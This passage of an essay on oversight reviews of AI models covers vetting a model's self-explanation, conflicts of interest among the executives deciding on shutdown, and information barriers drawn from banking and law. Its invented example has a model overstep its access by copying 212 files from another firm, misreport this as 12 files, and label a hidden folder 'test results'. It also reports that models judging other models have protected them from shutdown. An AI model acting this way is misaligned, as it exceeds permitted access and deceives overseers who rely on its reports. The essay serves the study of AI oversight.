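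Letting a manufacturer assess its own aircraft has advantages, because it knows them better than the regulator does. A model may likewise be the quickest source of information about its own actions. But Boeing had thousands of employees who could notice an error or object to it, whereas copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

Outside reviewers can correct some of this if they see more than the finished report. For a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received the unredacted text, an internal critique and sample data from the tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report on Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned survey evidence in another Anthropic report, citing research on how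 hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Outside reviewers still depend on the developer's cooperation. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Rules for the file

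The company in the example shouldn't exclude the model's account, because it may contain a true explanation that nobody else has thought of. But the company needs rules for adding the account to the file.

1. The executives read the logs and outside test results first, and write down what they think happened before they see the model's explanation. A fluent story can influence how they interpret every later log entry. Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and people may do the same. If the raw logs are too technical, the engineering lead prepares a timeline that contains none of the model's commentary.
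2. Every passage a model wrote has a label that names the model, gives the question it was answering and identifies anyone who edited the text. This includes summaries, translations, code comments and file names. Light editing by an employee does not remove the label.
3. The contact lead divides each explanation into separate claims and marks each one as confirmed, contradicted, misleading or unresolved. The file cites the record behind each mark.
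4. Somebody who did not interview the model writes the summary, using the logs and the checked claims. If the logs are too long for people to read, that person may use another developer's model, but has to check random entries by hand.
5. The engineering lead marks any record that the model could have altered. Where possible, the company uses logs on a system that the model cannot write to, or records held by another organisation.
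6. Whenever engineers change the model or its tools, the contact lead marks its earlier self-assessments as out of date.

The second rule is the easiest to break. An engineer who used the model to tidy a paragraph may forget to mention it or not think it counts. The company can save the model's output automatically and have software search the file for matching passages. This will catch copied text but miss most paraphrases.

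The third rule will leave some claims unresolved. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full inquiry into an agent's misconduct and its causes in training could take weeks or months. A ten-day review is too short for that, so the executives should decide in advance which unresolved claims are serious enough to keep the model out of service.

### One explanation, claim by claim

On the second day of the review, an engineer asks the model in the example to explain what it did. The model replies:

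"My instructions were to get the files by any available route. The network was already open. I believed the server was part of the test. I copied only the 12 files I needed, and I stopped when I saw that the server belonged to another company."

The explanation is short, polite and plausible. Before sending it to the executives, the contact lead separates it into five claims and asks the engineers to check each one. The results below are invented for this example.

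| Claim | What the records show | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions allowed any available route | The saved instructions contain those words | Confirmed |
| The network was already open | The gap existed, but the model sent 61 requests before it found it | Misleading |
| It believed the server was part of the test | It had opened a page with the other firm's name; 24 copies of the session gave conflicting answers | Unresolved |
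| It copied only the 12 files it needed | The other firm's log lists 212 files | Contradicted |
| It stopped when it saw who owned the server | It was still copying when engineers cut the connection | Contradicted |

The account is worth keeping because the first claim led to the wording of the instructions being added to the file. The advocate can now cite the instructions directly, without quoting the model.

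The second claim is true but slanted, and an engineer who checked only whether the gap existed would mark it as confirmed. "Already open" suggests the model came across the gap by chance, but the 61 requests suggest it was searching.

The company could check the fourth claim properly only because the other firm shared its records. The model's workspace contained 12 files at the end of the incident, which appeared to support its account. But the model had sent the other 200 to a temporary folder that a routine clean-up later emptied.

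The contact lead then checks the records for anything important that the model left out of its explanation. He finds that it had named the temporary folder "test results". The model wrote this name too, so he labels it. Otherwise, an executive who skimmed the log might take the folder for ordinary output.

An employee who has not spoken with the model writes the summary: "The test instructions allowed any available route. The model searched for an opening in the network and copied 212 files from another firm. It was still copying when engineers disconnected it. We do not know whether it knew who owned the server." The executives read this with the logs and write down their own view before they see the model's explanation, which is placed next to the table.

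The two contradicted claims don't prove that the model lied. If the engineer asked for the explanation in a fresh session, the model may have had no record of the incident and guessed. The contact lead therefore has the interviewers ask several copies of the saved session how many files the model copied, before any copy sees the other firm's log. If most answer 212, the original explanation was probably a guess made without the record. If most answer 12 although the saved session records all 212, the company has a more serious problem, because the model gives a false figure even with the correct one available. In either case, the executives shouldn't rely on the model's claim that no other copies of the files exist.

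## Checking whether the deciders depend on the system under review

The company now labels every passage the model wrote in the file, but the labels don't help if an executive asks the model to summarise the file. Suppose that before the incident, the company had given its staff a copy of the new model as a workplace assistant. An executive who uses it every day is in contact with it, and she would also lose her assistant if the company shut the model down. Giving her a different assistant would end the contact, but she would still have a reason to want the old one back.

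### How ordinary work defeats the barrier

The ban on contact already covers any copy of the model that an executive uses at work. She can break the ban without noticing, because she often uses the model without conversing with it. It may summarise her unread email, take minutes when the two leads brief her, or answer her searches of company documents. If the contact lead emails her a transcript, she may see the model's summary of the evidence before the evidence itself.

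American military officials also frequently used a data platform that included Anthropic's model Claude to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They could have used Claude to write a brief about whether to keep it, although nobody has reported that they did.

Deciders can also leak information to the system under review. An executive who pastes the file into her assistant gives the model the evidence against it, including log entries that the interviewers are holding back. If the assistant has a memory, the interviewers can't be sure what the model would have told them had it not seen that evidence.

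### Whether models favour their own text

A summary by the model under review could be slanted even if the model is not trying to survive. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own text above text that people judged equally good. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text.

Later work has weakened this finding. A model that gets a question wrong may also judge answers to it badly, and so may choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore checked, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, whether models chose their own wrong answers more often than another model's equally wrong ones. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant.

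The evidence is better that models prefer model-written text in general. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) had models choose between descriptions written by people and by models, and Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. Beyond this general preference, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The study covered five models, none released after 2024, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question. Other studies he cites found that models favoured others from their own family by 3 to 12 points.

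If the same preference affects summaries, any model writing them might give more weight to a polished explanation from the model under review than to an engineer's rough note. None of these experiments tested that, and choosing between product descriptions is very different from weighing a log against a model's excuse for its behavior.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged an action more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. A new session therefore avoids much of this leniency, but the executive would still be reading the model's own account of the case.

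Another developer's model is safer but may not be neutral. Fortune (2026) reported tests in which models assigned to assess other models sometimes protected them from shutdown. The executives should read the file itself and the summary an employee has checked against the logs. During the ten-day review, the company should also turn off the AI features in the executives' email, documents and meetings.

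### How much a company can have at stake

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, and the share has probably risen since. These figures don't measure what either company would lose by shutting down its model, since engineers could switch to an older model or a competitor's.

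Some of the work would be hard to do by hand. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, up to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced changes that an experienced developer would need more than 24 hours to reproduce without AI. AI models estimated these times, so they are uncertain.

A developer may also need its current model to build the next one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors this reliance was a risk because a model could pass its flaws on to its successors. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company also claims it will lose to its rivals unless its models start improving themselves. Executives who believe this have a strong reason to keep a model in service.

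The Pentagon is the best recent example of an organisation trying to give up a model. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to stop using Claude within six months, after Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff deliberately delayed the change. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built, and one federal agency's chief information officer expected the two sides to settle before the deadline. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

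The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, more than a month late. MyJoyOnline cites several people who said the military was still using it the week before, including in operations against Iran. Three weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

This was a customer's dispute with a supplier, not a safety review, but it shows that dependence can obstruct a decision after the deciders have made it. The review officer should therefore ask whether the people who vote on a shutdown, and the teams that would carry it out, depend on the system.

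### Why users misjudge their own dependence

Asking each executive how much she relies on the model would be the simplest check, but her answer may be badly wrong. In an early 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

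When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks he or she was assigned to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part.

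In a METR survey from May 2026, users reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake. A developer who turns down paid work to avoid working without AI is better evidence of dependence than any such estimate, although he may still be wrong about how much AI helps him.

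An executive's belief that she needs the model can distort her vote even if the belief is false. In the worked calculation, keeping an unsafe model does 10 units of harm and shutting down a safe one does 1. If *p* is the chance that the model is unsafe, the company should shut it down when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 9%. Suppose she also expects any shutdown to do one unit of harm to her personally. She will vote for shutdown only when 10*p* is greater than (1 − *p*) + 1, or when *p* is above 18%. She would therefore keep a model with a 15% chance of being unsafe, although the company would do better to shut it down.

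### What the law counts as an interest

During Prohibition, the mayor of an Ohio village fined Ed Tumey $100 for possessing alcohol. The mayor received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Tumey did not have to prove that the money had influenced the mayor.

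Two later cases help in judging executives who receive no fee for their verdict. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the justices let a mayor try such cases because he had a fixed salary and was only one of five commissioners running the city. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), they disqualified a mayor because he was responsible for his village's finances and his court's fines and fees supplied a large part of its income. A chief executive who has to meet a revenue target resembles the mayor of Monroeville, while an outside director on a fixed fee is closer to the mayor in *Dugan*.

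The American recusal statute, 28 U.S.C. 455, is stricter about ownership. A federal judge must withdraw if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child living with her has a financial interest, "however small", in a party, or any other interest that the outcome could substantially affect. The parties can waive her withdrawal only if the sole ground for it is that someone might reasonably question her impartiality, and only after she discloses the reason.

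At a company, the ownership rule would exclude every executive who holds shares. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so its executives can now see how news about a model affects their wealth.

American auditors may not own shares in a company they audit or check their own work, but they may buy its products as ordinary consumers. By that standard, using the model would not by itself disqualify an executive. But the exception doesn't solve the problem of contact, because the model, unlike an ordinary product, can summarise the evidence against itself.

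The international ethics code for accountants also sets a numerical threshold for dependence. If one listed client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm has to disclose this and have another accountant review its work. After five such years, it generally has to give up the client.

Sometimes everyone who could decide has a stake in the outcome. In *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over federal judges' pay, the Supreme Court ruled that judges could hear the case because no judge without a stake was available. A company can rarely rely on that reasoning, because it can appoint someone from outside.

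### Ways to reduce the dependence

When an executive has an interest that her reserve does not, the clearest remedy is for her to recuse herself. She can still write a statement for the file about what her teams would lose in a shutdown, and both leads can check it. The other executives need that information, but she should not weigh it herself.

The deciders can avoid contact with the system under review by using a substitute assistant until the review ends. The substitute should come from a different developer, since models may favour others from the same developer. If the company can't send secrets to a competitor, it can run a freely available model on its own machines. Ten days with a substitute would also measure the company's dependence on the system more accurately than anyone could guess it.

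Deciders from outside the affected teams have less to lose, but they may also understand less of the file. They would then depend more on the contact staff, who could end up making the decision in practice. An engineer who doesn't use the model should therefore explain the logs to any lawyer or finance director on the panel.

A fallback plan is the only one of these measures that reduces everybody's interest at once. It should list each tool that runs on the model, name a replacement, and estimate how long approval would take. The company needs to prepare it before any review. The Pentagon decided to drop Anthropic and only then ordered its contractors to report their reliance on it.

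The company should also test the plan by switching the model off for two days every few months. Staff who know the dates may put off tasks they don't want to do without AI, much as some developers in METR's trial kept such tasks out of it. The review officer should therefore choose the days at random and count postponed work as work that stopped.

### A disclosure questionnaire

The executives and their reserves should answer these questions every quarter and again on the first day of a review. The review officer checks the answers against records.

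| Question | Answer that disqualifies | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Have you used the model, or a tool that runs on it, since you learned that a review was likely? | Yes, to read or discuss the case on purpose, or any use you concealed | Account logs |
| On how many of the past 20 working days did you use it? | No number by itself | Account logs |
| Does any of your pay depend on keeping it in service? | Yes | Employment and bonus contracts |
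| Do you own shares or options in the company? | Not by itself, if every available decider does | Share register |
| Did you approve the training, access or test settings now in question? | Yes | Approval records |
| What work under you would stop if the company switched the model off today? | Work you are responsible for delivering, with no tested fallback | Results of the last drill |
| Would you gain from a shutdown, for example because you run a competing project? | Yes | Budgets and project lists |

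No evidence supports a particular cut-off for the second question, but someone who used the model on ten or more days should get a substitute assistant immediately, and the officer should prefer a reserve who rarely uses the model. For the fourth question, the officer should record the value of each person's holding and prefer an outsider who has none.

Suppose the chief executive's bonus depends on launching the model by March. She is disqualified, and her reserve takes her place. The head of operations used the model on 18 of the past 20 days, but his teams completed all their urgent work without it in the last drill. He can stay if he switches to a different AI assistant. The finance director rarely uses the model. She owns shares, but so does every reserve, so replacing her wouldn't remove the conflict of interest and she can stay too.

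If the answers disqualify so many people that the company can't fill three seats, the board should appoint outsiders. If it can't find any in time, the people with the least to lose should decide, and the file should record what each of them stands to lose.

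## Testing the barrier for leaks, with evidence from banks and law firms

Even after the company has decided who will vote, it can't see whether the barrier works. The no-contact rule relies on people to report their own breaches, and an executive may not realise that a remark she heard over coffee began with the model. Banks and law firms have long kept groups of colleagues apart for similar reasons, and researchers have used data to test some of the banks' barriers.

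### How the barriers work

A bank that lends to a company often learns of the company's plans before investors do. Under EU law, the bank's traders may still buy and sell that company's shares if an effective *information barrier* (or Chinese wall) keeps them from learning what the lenders know. A law firm needs a barrier when one of its lawyers used to work for a current client's opponent.

Banks start by separating people and files. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) lists separate entrances, soundproof partitions and recorded communications as typical barriers. Compliance staff also keep two lists of companies the bank holds secrets about. Traders may not trade shares of companies on the *restricted list*. The *watch list* is secret, so compliance staff can look for suspicious trades without revealing that anything is about to happen. If a trader has to learn a secret, for example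 to advise on the price of a planned share sale, compliance staff approve and record the disclosure, and the trader stops dealing in that company's shares.

Logs show who has had access to what. In 2012 the SEC, the American securities regulator, reported that brokerage firms often tracked which employees had opened confidential material and checked who could enter sensitive areas.

### How well they hold

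Outsiders can't see what a bank's lenders tell its traders, so researchers look for trades that inside knowledge would explain. In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) combined Germany's loan register with about 168 million trades that 47 banks made between 2012 and 2017. They called a trade suspicious if the bank bought before good news or sold before bad news, then reversed the trade after the news. A bank that traded at random would do this 25% of the time.

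Banks with no close lending relationship to a firm managed this for 25.8% of the unscheduled news events that moved its share price by more than 2%. The rate was 6.2 percentage points higher for banks that were the firm's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans. Banks earned roughly €400,000 more per quarter from trading such a borrower's shares than from trading another firm's.

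The banks' understanding of their borrowers' businesses is unlikely to explain their advantage, because the advantage disappeared when the lending ended, and expertise should last longer than that. Haselmann and colleagues also looked at events, such as mergers, that involved a borrower and a second firm to which the bank did not lend. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade suspiciously in the second firm's shares around the joint event, but showed no such skill around that firm's other news.

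Earlier studies, which Haselmann and colleagues summarise, found that mutual funds traded profitably in the shares of firms that borrowed from a bank in the funds' own group. *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) used brokers' trading records and found little evidence that investment banks' clients profited from the banks' advisory, underwriting or lending work.

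Lee and colleagues report the result most favorable to barriers. In 20 million currency trades from 2019 to March 2024, they found that when a bank's dealers made an unusually large trade, funds in the same group did not trade more that day than unrelated funds did. But there was no barrier between the funds within a group, and when one fund made such a trade, the others raised their trading by at least 1.8 standard deviations.

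Some information could still have leaked. The statistics rule out only an increase in trading of more than 0.53 standard deviations. Funds that regularly dealt with the same dealers, and probably did learn something from them, increased their trading by 0.76, so a leak about 70% as large could have gone unnoticed. A second test, for leaks from funds to dealers, could have missed one a little under half as large as the effect in the equivalent comparison.

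These studies disagree partly because they examined different people. Griffin and colleagues looked mainly for leaks to clients, while the German study covered trades that profited the banks themselves. A bank has more reason to use a secret than to give it away. Many studies of affiliated funds relied on quarterly holdings, which can't show whether a fund bought just before or just after the news. But the German data recorded every trade and still showed leaks, so poor data can't fully explain the disagreement.

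Enforcement may also matter. Lee and colleagues note that the German data come from years when American rules adopted after the 2008 crisis were still taking effect. The SEC now fines firms for weak barriers even without evidence that anyone misused a secret. The secrets also differ. Information about a currency trade loses its value within days, but a lender may know about a merger for weeks. This allows more time for a leak and for many small trades that a search for sudden bursts of trading would probably miss.

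The German banks built their profitable positions through many small trades. Their advantage also vanished when news moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all the insider trading cases the German regulator publicly described were in that range. This suggests that some traders knew what the regulator looked for. A company that tests its own barrier should likewise expect people to avoid any test whose details they know.

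### A deliberate leak and an improvised barrier

In January 2024 the investment bank Morgan Stanley agreed to pay about $249 million over its handling of block trades (sales of large quantities of shares). The SEC (2024) charged the bank and Pawan Passi, the former head of the desk that arranged these sales, with fraud for disclosing clients' plans to sell. Investment Executive's *Morgan Stanley sanctioned for misusing block info* reports allegations that outside investors used the tips to bet against the shares before the sale. The SEC also charged the bank with failing to enforce its information barriers.

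The desk's head needed to know about the sales, so a barrier between departments could not have kept the secret from him. Interviewers in a review likewise have to hear the model, so the company can only restrict and check what they pass on.

A British case shows why courts distrust barriers that a firm builds in a hurry. The accounting firm KPMG worked for Prince Jefri of Brunei from 1996 to 1998 and learned where he held his assets. About two months after the work ended, a Brunei state agency that the prince had once chaired hired KPMG to trace money missing from its funds. KPMG gave the new team a room in a separate building and its own computer servers, and admitted only people who confirmed that they had none of the prince's confidential information. KPMG's solicitors then interviewed the team and took sworn statements.

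In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still stopped the work. KPMG had assigned 168 people to the prince's affairs, and 11 of the roughly 50 people on the new project had previously worked for him. Lord Hope added that proving afterwards how a secret got out may be very difficult, so everything is likely to depend on the precautions.

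Three months later, in the England and Wales High Court's *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), Mr Justice Laddie quoted the main reasoning, by Lord Millett, who held that information moves around a firm unless special measures stop it, and that the firm has to show that its measures are effective, not just reasonable. He wanted a barrier to be an established part of the firm, "not created ad hoc" and dependent on sworn evidence from the firm's own staff.

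Laddie read this less strictly. His case concerned the merger of two accounting firms, one of which had advised people who were suing the other. He asked only whether the barrier would work, regardless of when the firm had built it. He allowed the merger to go ahead if the three advisers worked in different premises from everyone connected with the lawsuit and had no professional contact with them. The people on each side of the barrier were easier to identify than at KPMG, and Laddie made the firms list those on the side opposite the three advisers.

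A company that doesn't think of a barrier until after an incident is in KPMG's position, though it has far fewer people to separate. It should start by listing everyone who has already talked with the model or read its transcripts, including the three executives.

### Where leaks begin in an AI company

The people most likely to defeat a barrier are senior enough to oversee both sides. CU Times (2012) reports that SEC examiners found senior executives at some brokerages who had access to one unit's secrets while running another that could profit from them, with few restrictions or checks. At German banks, risk managers must see both loans and trades so that they can limit the bank's total exposure. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks tended to close a bet against a borrower before good news about it. Traders would do this if risk managers lowered their limits, but the trading records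 aren't enough to prove that this happened.

In an AI company, the chief executive may supervise the interviewers' department and also vote on shutdown, and a head of safety may read every transcript and then brief the board. The company can reassign some of these jobs during a review, but the contact lead and the review officer will still see both sides and may reveal something unintentionally. If the officer cancels a product demonstration the morning after a bad interview, an executive can guess why. The company should therefore impose any restrictions of this kind on the first day, before anyone knows what the interviews will show.

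Leaks can also happen through friendships. Laddie allowed the advisers to meet the other side socially because he thought a leak at a party was far-fetched. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999), by contrast, interpreted the House of Lords as wanting separate dining areas. Accountants can probably keep facts to themselves over lunch, but an interviewer who has grown fond of a model can convey that fondness without revealing any facts, which is another reason to keep interviewers and executives apart at lunch.

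Shared computer systems can leak information without anybody talking. The SEC alleged that traders at one brokerage had unrestricted access to customers' confidential information, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer Over Information Barrier Failures*. At an AI company, interview transcripts may be stored in a shared folder or chat channel. A company-wide search tool could then show an executive part of a transcript when she asks about something else.

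People can also learn from what colleagues stop saying. A plaintiff in Laddie's case warned that even "an innocent answer, or a silence" could help the other side. A trader who sees a company appear on the restricted list can guess that a deal is near. In a review, executives can tell that something has changed if an interviewer who used to joke about the model suddenly stops. The contact lead can reduce such clues by sending a short message in the same format every day, even when nothing has happened, with the number of sessions held and the time of the next delivery to the file.

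### Checks on logs, memories and wording

The review officer should first compare the access logs for interview material with a list of the executives, their reserves and their assistants. The logs should include the accounts that search tools and AI assistants use. This comparison will not detect information that people pass on in conversation.

Interviews can find some of those conversations. "Where did you first hear that the model apologised?" is a better question than "Has anyone told you about the interviews?", because the officer can check the answer against the dates when material entered the file. KPMG's experience shows why the company shouldn't rely on assurances alone.

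The officer can also check the executives' notes for distinctive phrases that the model used only in sessions outside the file. Phrases that appear in the file don't count, because the executives have read it. The reserves read the same file, so their notes provide a baseline. If an executive's notes contain nine such phrases and a reserve's contain two, the officer should ask where the nine came from. There could be an innocent explanation, such as an AI assistant having helped write the notes, since models often favour the same expressions.

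The German study also suggests a check on timing. If the executives write down their views before each delivery to the file, the officer can see whether an executive's view tends to move in the direction of the evidence before it arrives. An executive who guessed at random would move the right way before at least eight of ten deliveries about 5% of the time. A single review has too few deliveries for this check, but a company could combine the records from several reviews.

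### The marker test

A *marker* is a harmless, distinctive detail that exists only on the contact side. If an executive knows it, something has crossed the barrier. Markers should never concern the incident, because an invented detail might end up in the evidence. In the example, the company could run the test as follows:

1. The contact lead adds ten short sessions on unrelated subjects. In one, the interviewers ask the model to name an imaginary lighthouse. They don't know that the answer is a marker.
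2. The review officer records the ten answers, checks that none appears in the file, and keeps those transcripts out of it.
3. The officer searches the executives' questions and notes for the markers throughout the review.
4. The day before the vote, each executive receives a list of 40 phrases, consisting of the ten markers and 30 that the officer invented, and ticks any she has come across.

The invented phrases show how much an executive is guessing. If she ticks four of the 10 markers and 12 of the 30 invented phrases, she has ticked 40% of each and shows no sign of recognising the markers. Someone who picked just four phrases at random would get four markers about once in 435 attempts.

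Suppose a leak would expose each of the ten markers with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All ten would then stay hidden with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the test would detect the leak about 97% of the time. It would be much less likely to detect a smaller leak.

| Chance that a leak exposes each marker | Chance that ten markers detect it | Markers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
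| 0.3 | 97% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 59 |

The calculation also fails if the markers are not independent. If all ten are in one document that leaks either completely or not at all, the chance of detection falls from 97% to 30%, the same as for a single marker. If two markers are instead placed on each of five routes, such as one interviewer's conversations or one shared folder, the officer can tell from a hit where to look. But a leak along just one route exposes only two markers, so the chance of detecting it is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

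The company can estimate the true probability for its own staff in a rehearsal. The officer gives a few leaked pages to a volunteer who has no vote, then counts the markers that turn up in the volunteer's notes and ticked phrases. Lee and colleagues checked their method in a similar way, by confirming that it detected information passing between firms with no barrier between them.

How much a clean result should reassure the company depends on the estimated chance that a leak would expose each marker. Suppose the company used ten markers and thought beforehand that there was a 40% chance of a leak. If a leak had a 30% chance of exposing each marker, independently of the others, a clean test lowers the probability of a leak to about 2%. If that chance was only 10%, the probability of a leak is still about 19%.

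Even a perfect marker test would detect only leaked details. An interviewer is more likely to repeat a moving plea than a lighthouse's name, so the plea may cross the barrier without any of the markers. She may also pass on the model's persuasion through her tone or her choice of what to report, without repeating its words. And an executive who deliberately asked for private news of the model would probably keep it out of her notes and leave the phrases unticked.

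If a marker turns up, the officer should trace its route and look for anything else that travelled the same way, because the marker can't have influenced the vote. The no-contact rule then applies as it does to any other breach.
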